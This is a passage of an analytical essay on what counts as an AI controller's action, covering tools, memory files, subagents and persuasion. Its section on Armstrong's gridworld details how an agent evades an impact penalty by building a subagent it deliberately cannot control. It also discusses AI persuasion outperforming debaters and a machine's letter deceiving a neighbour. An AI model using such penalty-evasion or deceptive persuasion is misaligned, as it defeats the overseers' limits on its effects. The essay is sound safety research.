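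This answer is convincing about gateposts, and it makes the definition by value much easier to defend. It also shows that applying the definition takes more than a record of the machine's actual behaviour. To tell that a chip runs *f*, one has to know how its parts would have behaved in situations that never arose. One also has to divide the chip into parts and decide how to read their voltages before checking the rules.

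The engineer could do all this from the circuit diagram. The farmer could accept the text of *f* as easily as he does, since it is only a list of instructions. But as she understands the valley, it contains just a grey box with a light on it. To find *f* there, she would have to believe that the box has parts inside it and that each part would have behaved in a certain way on a wetter day.

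## Tools, subagents and persuaded people

Suppose the owners agree on all of this. Their controller is the language model again, and they define its output as the text that leaves the grey box. They have named the alternatives and located them, so neither disputes what the machine emitted on a given night. They still have to decide which later events to attribute to it. A neighbour owns a meadow downstream with its own gate, and the owners have promised him in writing that their machine won't flood the meadow. Davidson held that people only ever move their bodies and the rest is up to nature. If the machine likewise only emits text, it can't break this promise, even when its text leads to a flood in the meadow.

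The promise is worth something only if some of what follows the text counts as the machine's doing. The text could be a program that opens the neighbour's gate at midnight. It could set up a second machine that decides when to open the gate, or it could be a letter that persuades the neighbour to open it himself. Many people would blame the machine for the program, hesitate over the second machine, and blame only the neighbour in the case of the letter. They seem to judge by how much the thing between the text and the water decides for itself.

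### A stick in a dark room

A simple tool doesn't make decisions, but it can still fall on either side of the boundary between agent and world. The physicist Niels Bohr described someone feeling his way through a dark room with a stick. If he holds it loosely, the stick feels like an object in his hand, so it belongs to the world. If he grips it firmly, he stops noticing the stick and feels the wall at its tip, so the stick is part of him.

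Bohr was thinking about measurement, where physicists must distinguish the observer from what it observes. According to *Bohr, QBism, and Beyond* (2019), Heisenberg at one time treated the apparatus as in a way part of ourselves, and Pauli thought one could regard instruments as extensions of the observer's sense organs. Bohr rejected this and counted the apparatus among the things people observe, because they can see it and describe it in ordinary language. But in a passage that *Complementarity and Scientific Rationality* quotes, he also says that where one brings in the concept of observation is a question of convenience. The two statements are consistent if physicists choose for convenience which objects belong to the system under study, while the observer stays outside it.

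John von Neumann allowed more freedom, saying in a passage quoted in *Notes in Pure Mathematics & Mathematical Structures in Physics* (2021) that the boundary between observer and observed is arbitrary to a very large extent. In one of his examples the observer includes a thermometer, and in another the observer doesn't even include the eyes and the optic nerve. He could allow this because he had shown that the predictions for the experiment are the same wherever one puts the boundary. The owners can't, because their promise concerns what the machine does, and moving the boundary can change whether the machine's behavior satisfies it.

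Bohr's stick suggests a rule for tools. The tip of a firmly held stick goes wherever the hand goes, but if the grip is loose, its movement also depends on gravity and whatever the stick touches. The owners could therefore attribute a tool's movement to the machine as long as that movement follows reliably from the machine's output. A program that opens the gate at midnight follows the machine's text more exactly than any stick follows a hand, so under this rule the machine opened the gate.

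The rule's result is sensible here, but somebody has to know that the stick isn't cracked or that the program will run, which adds to what the owners must know about the world. The rule also has no limit. Water runs downhill more reliably than a stick follows a hand, so the rule attributes the flooded meadow to the machine too, along with the lost hay and the neighbour's smaller income. The neighbour may want the promise to cover all of this, but an agent can cause things that aren't part of it, and the meadow still isn't part of the machine.

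### Otto's notebook and the machine's files

Some tools take over part of an agent's thinking. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to see an exhibition in New York, he looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They point to four features of his case:

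1. Otto always has the notebook and rarely acts on such matters without consulting it.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically believes what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary, since people may acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

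If Clark and Chalmers are right, some movements are part of thinking. They cite experiments by Kirsh and Maglio on Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about a second. Players therefore turn shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they fit. An observer who listed every button press as an action would include some steps of the player's reasoning.

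The main objection comes from Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who argue that a thing can be closely connected to a thinking system without being part of it, and that Clark and Chalmers confuse the two. They joke that by Clark's reasoning a pencil thinks two and two make four because a mathematician is using it. Clark answers that neither a pencil nor a single neuron thinks, and that his claim is about the system that contains them. This is a fair reply to the joke, but it leaves open which systems to recognise. The four features will convince someone who already accepts that Otto and his notebook form one system, but someone who regards the notebook as a thing Otto reads can agree that all four are present without changing their mind.

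Many language models have a memory file, much like Otto's notebook, that they write in one session and read in the next. If the owners' software shows the model the entire file every morning, the file is always present and easier to get at than the notebook. Whether the model automatically accepts the contents depends on how its developers trained it. The fourth feature is the difficult one, because anyone with access to the disk can edit the file. Suppose the farmer adds the line "the neighbour wants his meadow flooded", and the model acts on it. If the fourth feature is required, her line is a message from outside, and the flood is at least partly her doing. If it isn't required, the line is the machine's own belief, much as a false memory is a person's own. To settle this, the owners would need the file's history, which its text doesn't contain.

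The answer also changes how many actions the machine took. If the file is part of the machine, adding a line is a step in its thinking. If the file is part of the environment, adding a line is an action, and reading it the next morning is an observation.

A code interpreter runs code the model writes and returns the result. The four features fit it badly, because the model can't have already accepted the result of a new calculation. Clark and Chalmers offer another test that suits it better, which counts an outside process as part of thinking if people would readily call it thinking had it happened in the head. The interpreter passes when it multiplies two numbers, because the network might have multiplied them itself. It fails when it sends the command that opens the gate, because opening a gate isn't thinking. By this test, whether the interpreter is part of the machine's mind or an ordinary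 tool can change from one line of code to the next.

This hardly matters for the owners' promise. A carpenter still drives in the nail, even though the hammer isn't part of the carpenter's mind. Programs become harder to classify as they make more of the choices. A script might open the gate at midnight on Thursday, or on the first night when the rain gauge shows less than five millimetres. A longer script might factor in the forecast and the price of hay, and revise its own rules every week, long after the session in which the model wrote it. At some point the script stops being a tool and becomes a subagent, a system that an agent builds or directs and that then acts through its own outputs.

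### A robot that builds a robot

Researchers who want to limit an AI system's effects on its surroundings have to decide whether a subagent's actions count. One proposal is an impact penalty, which lowers the system's score when it changes its surroundings too much. In one version, attainable utility preservation, the penalty applies to changes in the system's own ability to achieve various other goals. Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, uses a small simulated world to show how a subagent can get round this penalty.

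The world is a grid of squares. A robot, A, can move one square per turn, handle objects in the eight squares around it, speak, or do nothing. Three pieces lie next to A, which it can assemble into a second robot, SA, with the same abilities. A gets a reward of 1 the first time a robot moves onto a blue button.

There is also a red button, which stands for something dangerous that the designers don't want A to be able to do quickly. They define a second reward, *R*, which is 1 the first time any robot moves onto the red button. A isn't trying to get *R*, which the designers use only to measure A's power. They work out how much of this reward A could get if it went only for the red button.

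That amount depends on distance, because a later reward is worth less. Each turn of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1. If A is *d* moves from the red button and there is no subagent, the value of *R* to A is

$$V^R_A = \gamma^{d}.$$

A starts eight moves away. With γ = 0.9, the value is 0.9^8, or about 0.43.

To turn this value into a penalty, the designers need a baseline, meaning a state of the world with which to compare the present one. The inaction baseline is the state that would exist if A had done nothing since the start. Nothing else in this world moves by itself, so the baseline is simply the starting state. They also need to decide which differences count. If they penalise only gains in power, the penalty is

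$$D = \max(0,\ \gamma^{d} - \gamma^{8}).$$

A incurs no penalty while it stays at least eight moves from the red button. One move from the button, *R* is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.9 − 0.43 = 0.47, multiplied by the weight the designers chose.

The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one. If the weight is high, A's best route on its own is a winding corridor that takes 28 turns. The reward at the end is then worth 0.9^28, or about 0.05, at the start. But a second robot, SA, could reach the blue button by the short route in nine turns. If A needs five turns to build SA, the reward arrives after 14 turns and is worth about 0.23. Building SA gets the reward sooner than walking the corridor whenever the building takes fewer than 19 turns.

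On its way, SA passes right above the red button, and A receives no penalty. SA could press the button on its next move, but the penalty depends on what A could do, and A is still eight moves away.

A avoids a penalty for having a second robot, which could help it reach the red button, by programming SA before attaching its legs. Under this program, which A makes hard to change, SA stands still until it sees that A is not pursuing *R*, then heads for the blue button. The designers calculate A's power as if A were pursuing *R*. In that case SA would never move, so A would have exactly the power it had without SA. But A never actually pursues *R*, so SA sets off for the blue button.

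### Giving up control

The trick works only if A can't command SA. Suppose SA stands just above the red button and would obey if A shouted "go south". A could then get the button pressed in one turn, and its penalty would be 0.47 again. Armstrong concludes that if A has total control over SA, SA's actions are really A's actions.

The owners could turn this remark into a rule that a later event is the machine's doing to the extent that the machine could still have changed it. The rule agrees with Bohr's stick, because a person can redirect a stick that he holds firmly. But it also lets an agent avoid responsibility by giving up control. If the machine sets up a second controller to flood the meadow on Friday and makes sure that it can't call the controller off, then by this rule the machine didn't flood the meadow. We don't judge people this way, since we hold someone who plants a time bomb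 responsible for the explosion even if he can't defuse it.

The owners would do better to consider the control the machine had when it set up the second controller, and ask what would have happened on Friday if it had set up a different one, or none. To answer, they would need a model of the controller and the valley, and each owner would use their own.

Armstrong points out that A can also reduce the penalty without building anything, by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty is defined by what A might do later. If A could make itself unable to turn while walking, it couldn't step sideways onto the red button, so it could take the short route itself.

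The obvious fix is to include SA's power in the penalty, since SA "could" have gone south and A "could" have programmed it to. But the designers would then have to define in advance what a subagent is and which policies it might have followed. Armstrong replaces SA with a boulder that rolls past the red button. It makes no sense to suppose that the boulder decided to go south, because its momentum and the laws of physics determine where it goes. SA's program and the laws of physics also determine where SA goes, so it isn't clear why one should imagine a different choice for SA but not for the boulder.

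The experiment with the mouse on ice suggests that a subagent differs from a boulder in that it would choose differently if its actions had different effects. This separates a boulder from a robot that adapts, but not from the simplest kind of SA, a robot with no brain that just goes straight ahead. Such a robot fails the test for agency in *Discovering Agents*, as the boulder does, but it still gets A its reward. Including only the subagents that adapt would give A a reason to build one that doesn't.

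Even counting robots is not easy outside a gridworld. If a thousand copies of one program worked on a task together and sent each other messages, an observer could count them as a thousand agents or as one agent with a thousand output channels.

### How far the loophole goes

In Armstrong's account, A still faces some restrictions even with a subagent. If the red button lies in the middle of the short route, SA has to cross it. A could then get *R* just by waiting, and as SA approaches the button, the value of *R* to A rises from about 0.48 to 1. This increases A's penalty, so A does better to send SA the long way round. The penalty still discourages A and SA from pressing the red button, though it no longer stops them from being able to press it quickly.

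Designers can also penalise losses of power. In another version, A has to give SA its own legs and can then no longer reach the red button. A is penalised for this loss unless SA remains obedient and would press the button on A's order. A therefore has a reason to build a subagent it controls, whereas a penalty on gains in power gives it a reason to build one it doesn't. If designers penalise both gains and losses, A needs a partly obedient subagent that would go to the red button when told but take exactly eight turns to get there.

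Other baselines can make the loophole larger. The stepwise inaction baseline compares the present state with the state that would exist if A had done nothing on the last turn only. Once SA is running, A can do nothing from then on. The two states are then always identical, so the penalty is zero whatever SA does.

All of this happens in a toy world. If there were many auxiliary rewards instead of a single *R*, A would have to keep its power over each of them close to the baseline while it built SA. Armstrong argues that a capable agent could probably do this, since he found ways himself in simple cases. He also argues that the penalty for building SA only needs to be lower than the penalty for doing the job some other way. He does not prove that such an agent would always succeed.

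A penalty that doesn't refer to A closes this loophole. *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, an earlier post in the same series, considers one called twenty billion questions, which compares the expected values of a very large number of variables with what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is the same whether A or SA changed a variable.

The owners could likewise change their promise from "the machine won't flood the meadow" to "the meadow will be no wetter than it would have been without the machine." They would no longer have to attribute anything, but they would have to estimate how wet the meadow would have been, which requires a model of the valley. They would also be responsible for anything the neighbour did differently because the machine was there, such as leaving his own gate open because he believed theirs was shut.

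### Watching for any change at all

In the comments on *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, one reader proposes a way to penalise the creation of a subagent without defining "subagent". The proposal uses inaction rollouts, which compare what happens if A acts once and then waits with what happens if A only waits. The designers add a reward for reaching any state other than the starting one. If A only waits, the gridworld doesn't change and there is no reward. If A builds a subagent, SA, and then waits, SA moves around and changes the state, which triggers the reward, and the difference counts against A.

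Another commenter objects that this requires identifying subagents in general, which may be an unsolvable problem. The first commenter replies that the designers have to recognise only the starting state and needn't tell any of the other states apart. This seems right. The objector also argues that penalising A for building SA isn't enough, because that penalty has to be larger than the penalty on whatever A would do instead. Building a subagent with very fine control over the rewards might be the least penalised way for A to achieve anything useful. The first commenter agrees that the comparison matters, and claims only to have shown that A can't build a subagent without incurring a penalty.

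The proposal depends on the world staying the same when the agent does nothing. In the valley, the water level changes constantly whether or not the machine acts. The valley would leave its starting state within a minute in both cases, so the difference meant to reveal a subagent would vanish. The owners could repair this by ignoring changes that don't matter, such as ripples, and watching for the ones that do. The engineer would then want to watch the level of the aquifer, but the farmer has no concept of an aquifer.

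### Free and informed acts

A comment under Armstrong's post considers a more familiar intermediary, Alice and Bob's son Carl, who walks around and breaks a vase. The commenter says that who is responsible depends on many things, including Carl's age. Another commenter replies that responsibility is a distraction when the aim is to measure impact. That is reasonable if the only question is how much has changed. But the owners promised that their machine wouldn't flood the meadow, so if the neighbour opens the gate after reading the machine's letter, they need to know whether he or the machine flooded the meadow.

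In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the rule that a free, deliberate and informed human act begins a new causal chain. They found this rule in both court decisions and ordinary speech. One of their examples is a man who throws a lighted cigarette into the bracken beside a forest. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, the man caused the fire, because a breeze doesn't begin a new chain. But if the flames are about to go out and a stranger who has nothing to do with him deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused the fire, even though the forest still wouldn't have burned without the cigarette.

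If the intervening person's act isn't free or isn't informed, the causal chain continues through it. Someone who gives a nurse poison and tells her it is medicine has poisoned the patient, because the nurse didn't know it was poison. Someone who makes a clerk open a safe at gunpoint is responsible for the theft, because the clerk didn't act freely. The law makes similar allowances for young children, for people who are too ill to understand what they are doing, and for people who act in an emergency to save themselves or others.

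Honest persuasion isn't one of these exceptions. Hart and Honoré distinguish persuading someone, which gives him a reason to act, from causing an event. English criminal law draws a similar line. In 2007 the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man named Kennedy. He had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The dead man was an adult who had made his own choice, so Kennedy had not administered the drug. A court can still punish somebody who encourages a crime without finding that he committed the act himself.

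By this rule, a letter that gives the neighbour good reasons to open his gate doesn't break the owners' promise. The rule is also attractive because it sets a point where the machine's action ends, which the stick and the second robot didn't provide. That point is the first free and informed human decision, and one can state it without mentioning aquifers.

### A contest with champion debaters

The rule is harder to accept if a machine can reliably get people to do what it argues for. Evidence on this has improved. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, reports four preregistered experiments in which AI systems competed with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

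In the first experiment, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned the participant to a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants rated the position again afterwards. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured persuasion as the shift in ratings beyond the control group's shift.

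The human persuaders ranged from random online workers, through the best performers in the researchers' 1,154-person persuasion tournament, to elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them came back after coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written in their place.

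| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The most persuasive person, a coached debater, produced an estimated shift of 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In a later experiment that measured behaviour instead of opinions, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

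Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether length and speed explained the AI's advantage. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to an average of 51 words and a delay of about 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They conclude that the AI's advantage comes from supplying more information faster.

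Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiments are good evidence that the conversations changed people's opinions and donations. They don't show that what the participants then did counts as the AI's own action. Hart and Honoré count giving someone information as giving her a reason, so a participant who changed her mind after learning several true facts acted for herself. It would be different if the facts were false or if she had felt unable to refuse. Ratings and donation amounts don't show whether either was the case.

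Averages also don't show which people the AI moved. If 48 out of 100 opponents change sides after talking to an AI, and 34 out of 100 similar people do so after talking to a person, then at least 14 of the 48 would not have changed sides with the human persuader, but nobody can tell which ones. The owners need to know whether one neighbour, on one night, had already meant to open the gate, and they couldn't work that out even from a perfect estimate of how persuasive their machine is.

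The experiment with shorter messages may be more useful to the owners. The researchers reduced the AI's influence by 4.2 points by limiting only the length and speed of its replies, without changing its vocabulary. The owners could limit their machine to one letter of at most 50 words every two minutes, and check this at the grey box without deciding who is responsible for what happens next. They would still need evidence about people to know that the limit was worth having, and the limited machine would still be about as persuasive as a coached debater.

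### What the neighbour believed

To apply Hart and Honoré's rule, the owners need a model of the neighbour. They have to know that he is a person and that no program was answering letters in his name, and also whether he understood the letter, whether he took any of it as a threat, and whether he could have refused. Most of this concerns his beliefs and desires. The engineer and the farmer have both known him for years and describe him in much the same terms, so this part of the model may be ontology-neutral for the two of them.

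But the rule also requires the neighbour to have been informed, and that depends on more than his state of mind. Suppose the machine writes to him that the aquifer under his meadow is falling and that his well will run dry unless he lets some water in. He believes it, opens his gate, and floods the meadow. The owners agree on what the letter said, and that he read it calmly and made up his own mind. The engineer has measured the aquifer and thinks the letter was true, so he concludes that the neighbour made an informed choice and flooded his own meadow. The farmer doesn't believe the aquifer exists, so she concludes that the machine deceived the neighbour and flooded the meadow.

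## Using one action list for people with different world models

The engineer and the farmer can't settle whether the machine deceived their neighbour, because the answer depends on the aquifer. They had hoped to avoid such arguments by sharing only a list of actions, which each would judge by their own model of the valley. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) works out how a machine should choose actions under a plan like this.

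### Separate models, shared labels

Critch and Russell call the people a machine acts for its principals. Each principal *j* describes the machine's decision problem with seven items:

$$D^j = (S^j, A, T^j, U^j, O, \Omega^j, n).$$

$S^j$ is the set of possible world states. $T^j$ gives the probability of each next state after each action, $\Omega^j$ gives the probability of each observation in each state, and $U^j$ gives the utility of each sequence of states. These four have a superscript *j* because they can differ between principals. The set of actions *A*, the set of observations *O* and the number of steps *n* have no superscript. Two descriptions are compatible if they have the same *A*, *O* and *n*, so any policy for one is also a policy for the other.

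The engineer's states can therefore include the level of the aquifer and the farmer's can include the condition of the spring, and nobody has to translate between them. The engineer and the farmer only need to use the same codes, sensor readings and number of nights.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, where each principal judges by their own beliefs. This is a weak requirement because a policy that serves one principal and ignores the other also meets it, as Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work.

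John Harsanyi had already shown that when the principals have the same beliefs, one can find such policies by giving each principal's utility a fixed weight and maximising the expected value of the weighted sum. Critch and Russell show that this doesn't work when beliefs differ.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot will see the colour before it acts.

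If the robot splits the cake evenly, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose instead that it gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob also expects 27 by his own beliefs. Both prefer this policy to an even split because each thinks they will probably get the whole cake.

A robot with fixed weights can't follow that policy. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, giving Alice the cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. Whatever the colour, the robot gives all the cake to Bob if *r* is below 1/3, splits it if *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it all to Alice if *r* is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two actions tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but then one of the two people expects at most 20.

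Critch and Russell's theorem replaces the fixed weights with weights that change. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights $w^j$, it always chooses an action *a* that maximises

$$\sum_j w^j \; P^j(o_{\le i} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})) \; E^j[U^j \mid h_i, a].$$

Here $h_i$ is the history of past actions and observations so far. The middle factor is the probability principal *j* assigned to the observations, supposing someone had simply set the past actions. The last factor is the utility *j* expects from the action, given the history and the rest of the policy.

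Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, splitting it scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, and giving it to Bob scores 1.5. If the cake is green, Alice's and Bob's numbers swap, so the robot carries out the bet.

Weight therefore moves towards the principal whose predictions fit the observations better. The robot relies more on that person's beliefs and also gives more priority to what that person wants. This is odd, since making better predictions doesn't make someone more deserving. Critch grants that it is a little counterintuitive, but it follows from Pareto optimality. If the weights stayed fixed, the robot would turn down some bet that both principals wanted it to make.

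People might still refuse such a policy. A referee of a later version of the work, in a review that NIPS published in 2018, doubted that human principals would feel good about it. People often prefer a fair arrangement to an unfair one that is Pareto-optimal.

### When 1 means "open" to one owner and "shut" to the other

To see what the theorem requires people to share, it helps to look at the probability that principal *j* gives to a complete history of states, observations and actions under a policy π:

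$$P^j(\bar s, \bar o, \bar a; \pi) = P^j(s_1) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P^j(o_i \mid s_i)\, \pi(a_i \mid h_i)\, P^j(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i).$$

The last factor, which gives the effects of an action, belongs to principal *j*. Each principal can therefore believe that a label has any effects, including the opposite of those another principal believes it has.

Suppose both owners want the gate open, which is worth 10 a night to each. The engineer believes that a 1 opens the gate and a 0 shuts it. The farmer believes that the repairman swapped the leads, so the codes do the reverse. Each thinks the motor does what they expect 90% of the time. The machine starts by giving their beliefs equal weight, so the two codes tie on the first night and it picks one at random. Say it sends a 1 and the sensor reads "open". The engineer had given this reading a probability of 0.9 and the farmer 0.1, so the weights become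 0.9 and 0.1. On the second night, sending a 1 scores 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 and sending a 0 scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. The machine therefore sends a 1, even though the owners still disagree about what a 1 does.

The machine needs each owner's probabilities for sensor readings after given codes and expected utilities for sending each code. The engineer can work these out from a model with an aquifer, and the farmer from one with a spring. This helps their plan, but it is less private than they hoped, because Critch and Russell assume that the principals know one another's initial beliefs. They also assume that the principals know which policy the machine follows and that learning of the disagreement doesn't change their minds any further. The referee who worried about fairness also doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough.

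Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tried the method on a simulated frozen lake, where an agent can move north, south, east or west. One principal believes that every move works, while the other believes that 20% of moves take the agent to a neighbouring square it wasn't aiming for. Each wants the agent to reach a different goal.

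In a run where moves always worked, the agent first headed for the second principal's goal. Each successful move multiplied that principal's relative weight by 0.8, so after eight moves it had fallen to 0.8^8, or about 17%, of its starting value. The agent then turned towards the other goal. In a run where moves could fail, the first move failed. The principal who believed in perfect moves had given failure zero probability, so that principal's weight fell permanently to zero.

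Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal expected as each run went on. In the run without failures, the second principal expected to do well until the agent turned, and then that expectation fell sharply. A principal in that position might want to end the arrangement, and if the farmer were losing, she could walk up to the gate and pull out the plug. The test is small, but it clearly shows two people using the word "north" differently, one for a sure thing and the other for a gamble.

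### Replaced commands and rewritten programs

In the formula for a complete history, the factor $\pi(a_i \mid h_i)$ has no index *j*. Every principal uses the same factor, so they must all believe that the agreed policy selects the actions. This is a belief about the world, and a principal could reject it.

Suppose Bob suspects that Alice's brother intercepts one command in ten, whatever the command is, and makes the robot give Alice the whole cake. Bob now expects 0.9 × 27 = 24.3 from the bet instead of 27. He would still take it, since he now expects only 0.9 × 20 = 18 from an even split. If an action means a command, Bob can include the suspicion in his beliefs about the effects of actions. He believes that the command "give Bob the cake" gets him the cake with probability 0.9 and gets it for Alice with probability 0.1.

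Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, use the same move in general. They study agents whose chosen action gives way, with probability α, to one that an adversary picks. They prove that planning against this adversary is equivalent to planning against the worst of a certain set of transition probabilities and rewards. If the replacement is always the same action *b*, the new transition probabilities are

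$$P'(s' \mid s, a) = (1 - \alpha)\, P(s' \mid s, a) + \alpha\, P(s' \mid s, b).$$

For Bob, α is 0.1 and *b* is giving Alice the whole cake.

This doesn't work if an action means what the robot hands over. Once the robot has handed Bob the cake, he doesn't doubt that he has it. He doubts that the policy determines what the robot hands over, and the formula can't represent this doubt. Critch and Russell's table for the example uses the reading that fails, because it equates the action with the resulting division of the cake. Their theorem doesn't depend on that reading, so Bob can ask for a list of commands instead. He would be choosing a level for the list, as the owners had to do with their wire and gate.

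Researchers who study interference usually represent both the action an agent chooses and the action that is carried out. Kenton and colleagues model an agent whose decisions a human can override, and they put a variable for the possibly overridden decision between the agent's decision and the state. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a disturbance of limited size to the action the policy chose and calls the sum the action the agent takes.

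A suspicion about the program as a whole is harder to represent. Suppose Bob thinks that Alice's brother reads the robot's program before it runs. If the program would give Bob the whole cake for at least one colour, the brother replaces it with one that always gives Alice the whole cake. Otherwise he leaves it alone. Compare a program that always splits the cake with one that splits a red cake but gives Bob all of a green one. When the cake is red, both programs would command a split, but Bob believes that installing the first leads to a split and installing the second leads to Alice getting everything. The state and the command are the same but the outcomes differ, so probabilities that depend only on the state and the command cannot represent what he believes.

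*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) defines a model general enough for this case. Its function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ gives the probability that action *a* occurs in state *s* when the agent's entire policy is π. The paper calls π the virtual policy and the pattern of actions that actually occur the empirical policy. Bob agrees with Alice about the virtual policy but not the empirical one.

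To fit his suspicion into Critch and Russell's model, Bob would have to treat installing a program as the first action and include the installed program in the state, so that the effects of later commands could depend on it. With two colours and three ways to divide the cake, there are 3 × 3 = 9 programs that don't use chance, so a list of three actions becomes a list of nine. The list would be much longer for the gate machine. If it takes ten yes-or-no readings, there are 1,024 situations it could face and 2^1,024 rules for choosing a code.

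Even a list of policies may not distinguish enough options. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, a supervisor tries to interpret the inner workings of a neural network and lets the agent continue only if satisfied. Two networks could follow the same policy and only one of them pass, so the list would have to contain networks rather than policies. Alice and Bob would then agree on which file somebody copies onto the robot, but could disagree about everything that happens after that.

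The suspicion also breaks a step in the proof of the theorem. Critch and Russell assume that a machine can toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies, and that this is worth the average of the two policies' values. Bob believes that a program that always splits the cake is worth 20 to him, and that one that makes the colour bet is worth 0 because the brother would replace it. A program that tosses a coin between the two should then be worth 10. But it is worth 0, because it might give Bob the whole cake, so the brother would replace it too. Alice and Bob can restore the average by tossing the coin themselves and installing whichever program wins. The theorem therefore applies again if the list of actions is a list of things to install.

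### Whose record of the frozen night?

The weights depend on what the machine has done and seen, so the principals must also agree on that record, though they can disagree about why it contains what it does. In Critch and Russell's version of the cake example, Alice and Bob disagree about the colour of the cake. In Critch's earlier version, they agree about the cake but disagree about whether the robot's sensor will show it with a red or a green tint. The weights change in the same way in both versions because Alice and Bob accept what the sensor reported.

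The owners have already disagreed about a record once, on the night the motor stalled. The engineer would enter a 1 for that night, and the farmer would enter a 0. Under the theorem, this difference affects how much say each of them has from then on.

Suppose the engineer and the farmer start with equal weights, and each has told the machine how likely the gate is to stay shut after a 1. The engineer, who chose the motor, said 10%, and the farmer said 50%. If the night's record is "sent 1, gate shut", the farmer gave that outcome five times the probability the engineer did, so her weight rises to 5/6. If the record is "sent 0, gate shut", the weights stay equal, because both were certain the gate would stay shut after a 0. Recording the farmer's own account, that the machine sent 0, would therefore leave her with 1/2 of the control instead of 5/6.

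An owner could also doubt the machine's memory. Critch and Russell assume that the policy always receives the full history. If the farmer thinks a sensor sometimes gives false readings, she can allow for this in $\Omega^j$, her probabilities for observations. But if she thinks somebody edits the stored readings afterwards, she believes the machine acts on a different history from the one in the formula. The owners could fix this by treating the memory's contents each evening as that evening's observation, but they would then need their own trustworthy record to calculate the weights.

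### Messages that come early

The action list can be too short for one of the principals. Suppose the machine sends its code sometime between six and seven each evening. The engineer thinks the exact minute makes no difference. The farmer thinks the neighbour downstream watches for the light on the controller and takes half the water if it comes on early. In her model, both the code and its timing affect the valley, but the list contains only the codes 0 and 1.

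If the machine always sends a 1 at six and a 0 at seven, the farmer can count the neighbour's response among the effects of each code. But if the time depends on how long the program takes to calculate, two programs with the same policy can have different effects. She then has the same problem Bob had with the brother who read programs.

Critch rules out one channel of this kind by assuming that the random numbers his machine stores for its coin tosses can affect the environment only through its actions. He calls his setting "Cartesian" and considers it highly inappropriate for a machine that somebody may copy or simulate. If the neighbour predicted the gate by running a copy of the program on his laptop, the program would affect the valley through the laptop too. No label sent down the wire would cover that effect unless the owners defined the output as the value the program computes, wherever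 it runs.

The owners can fix the timing problem, at least, by replacing the two codes with four labels, "0 early", "0 late", "1 early" and "1 late", and having the machine choose among them. The engineer gives the early and late versions of each code the same effects in his world model, so he doesn't have to believe anything about the neighbour. Each principal could add labels in this way for the channels they worry about, and everyone else could treat the additions as duplicates.

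But the machine must be able to control each new label, and both owners must be able to tell which one it sent. The farmer can therefore add the minute when the light comes on. She can't add a label if she only suspects that the machine reveals something in a way she can't identify.

### How a two-speed motor changes a vote

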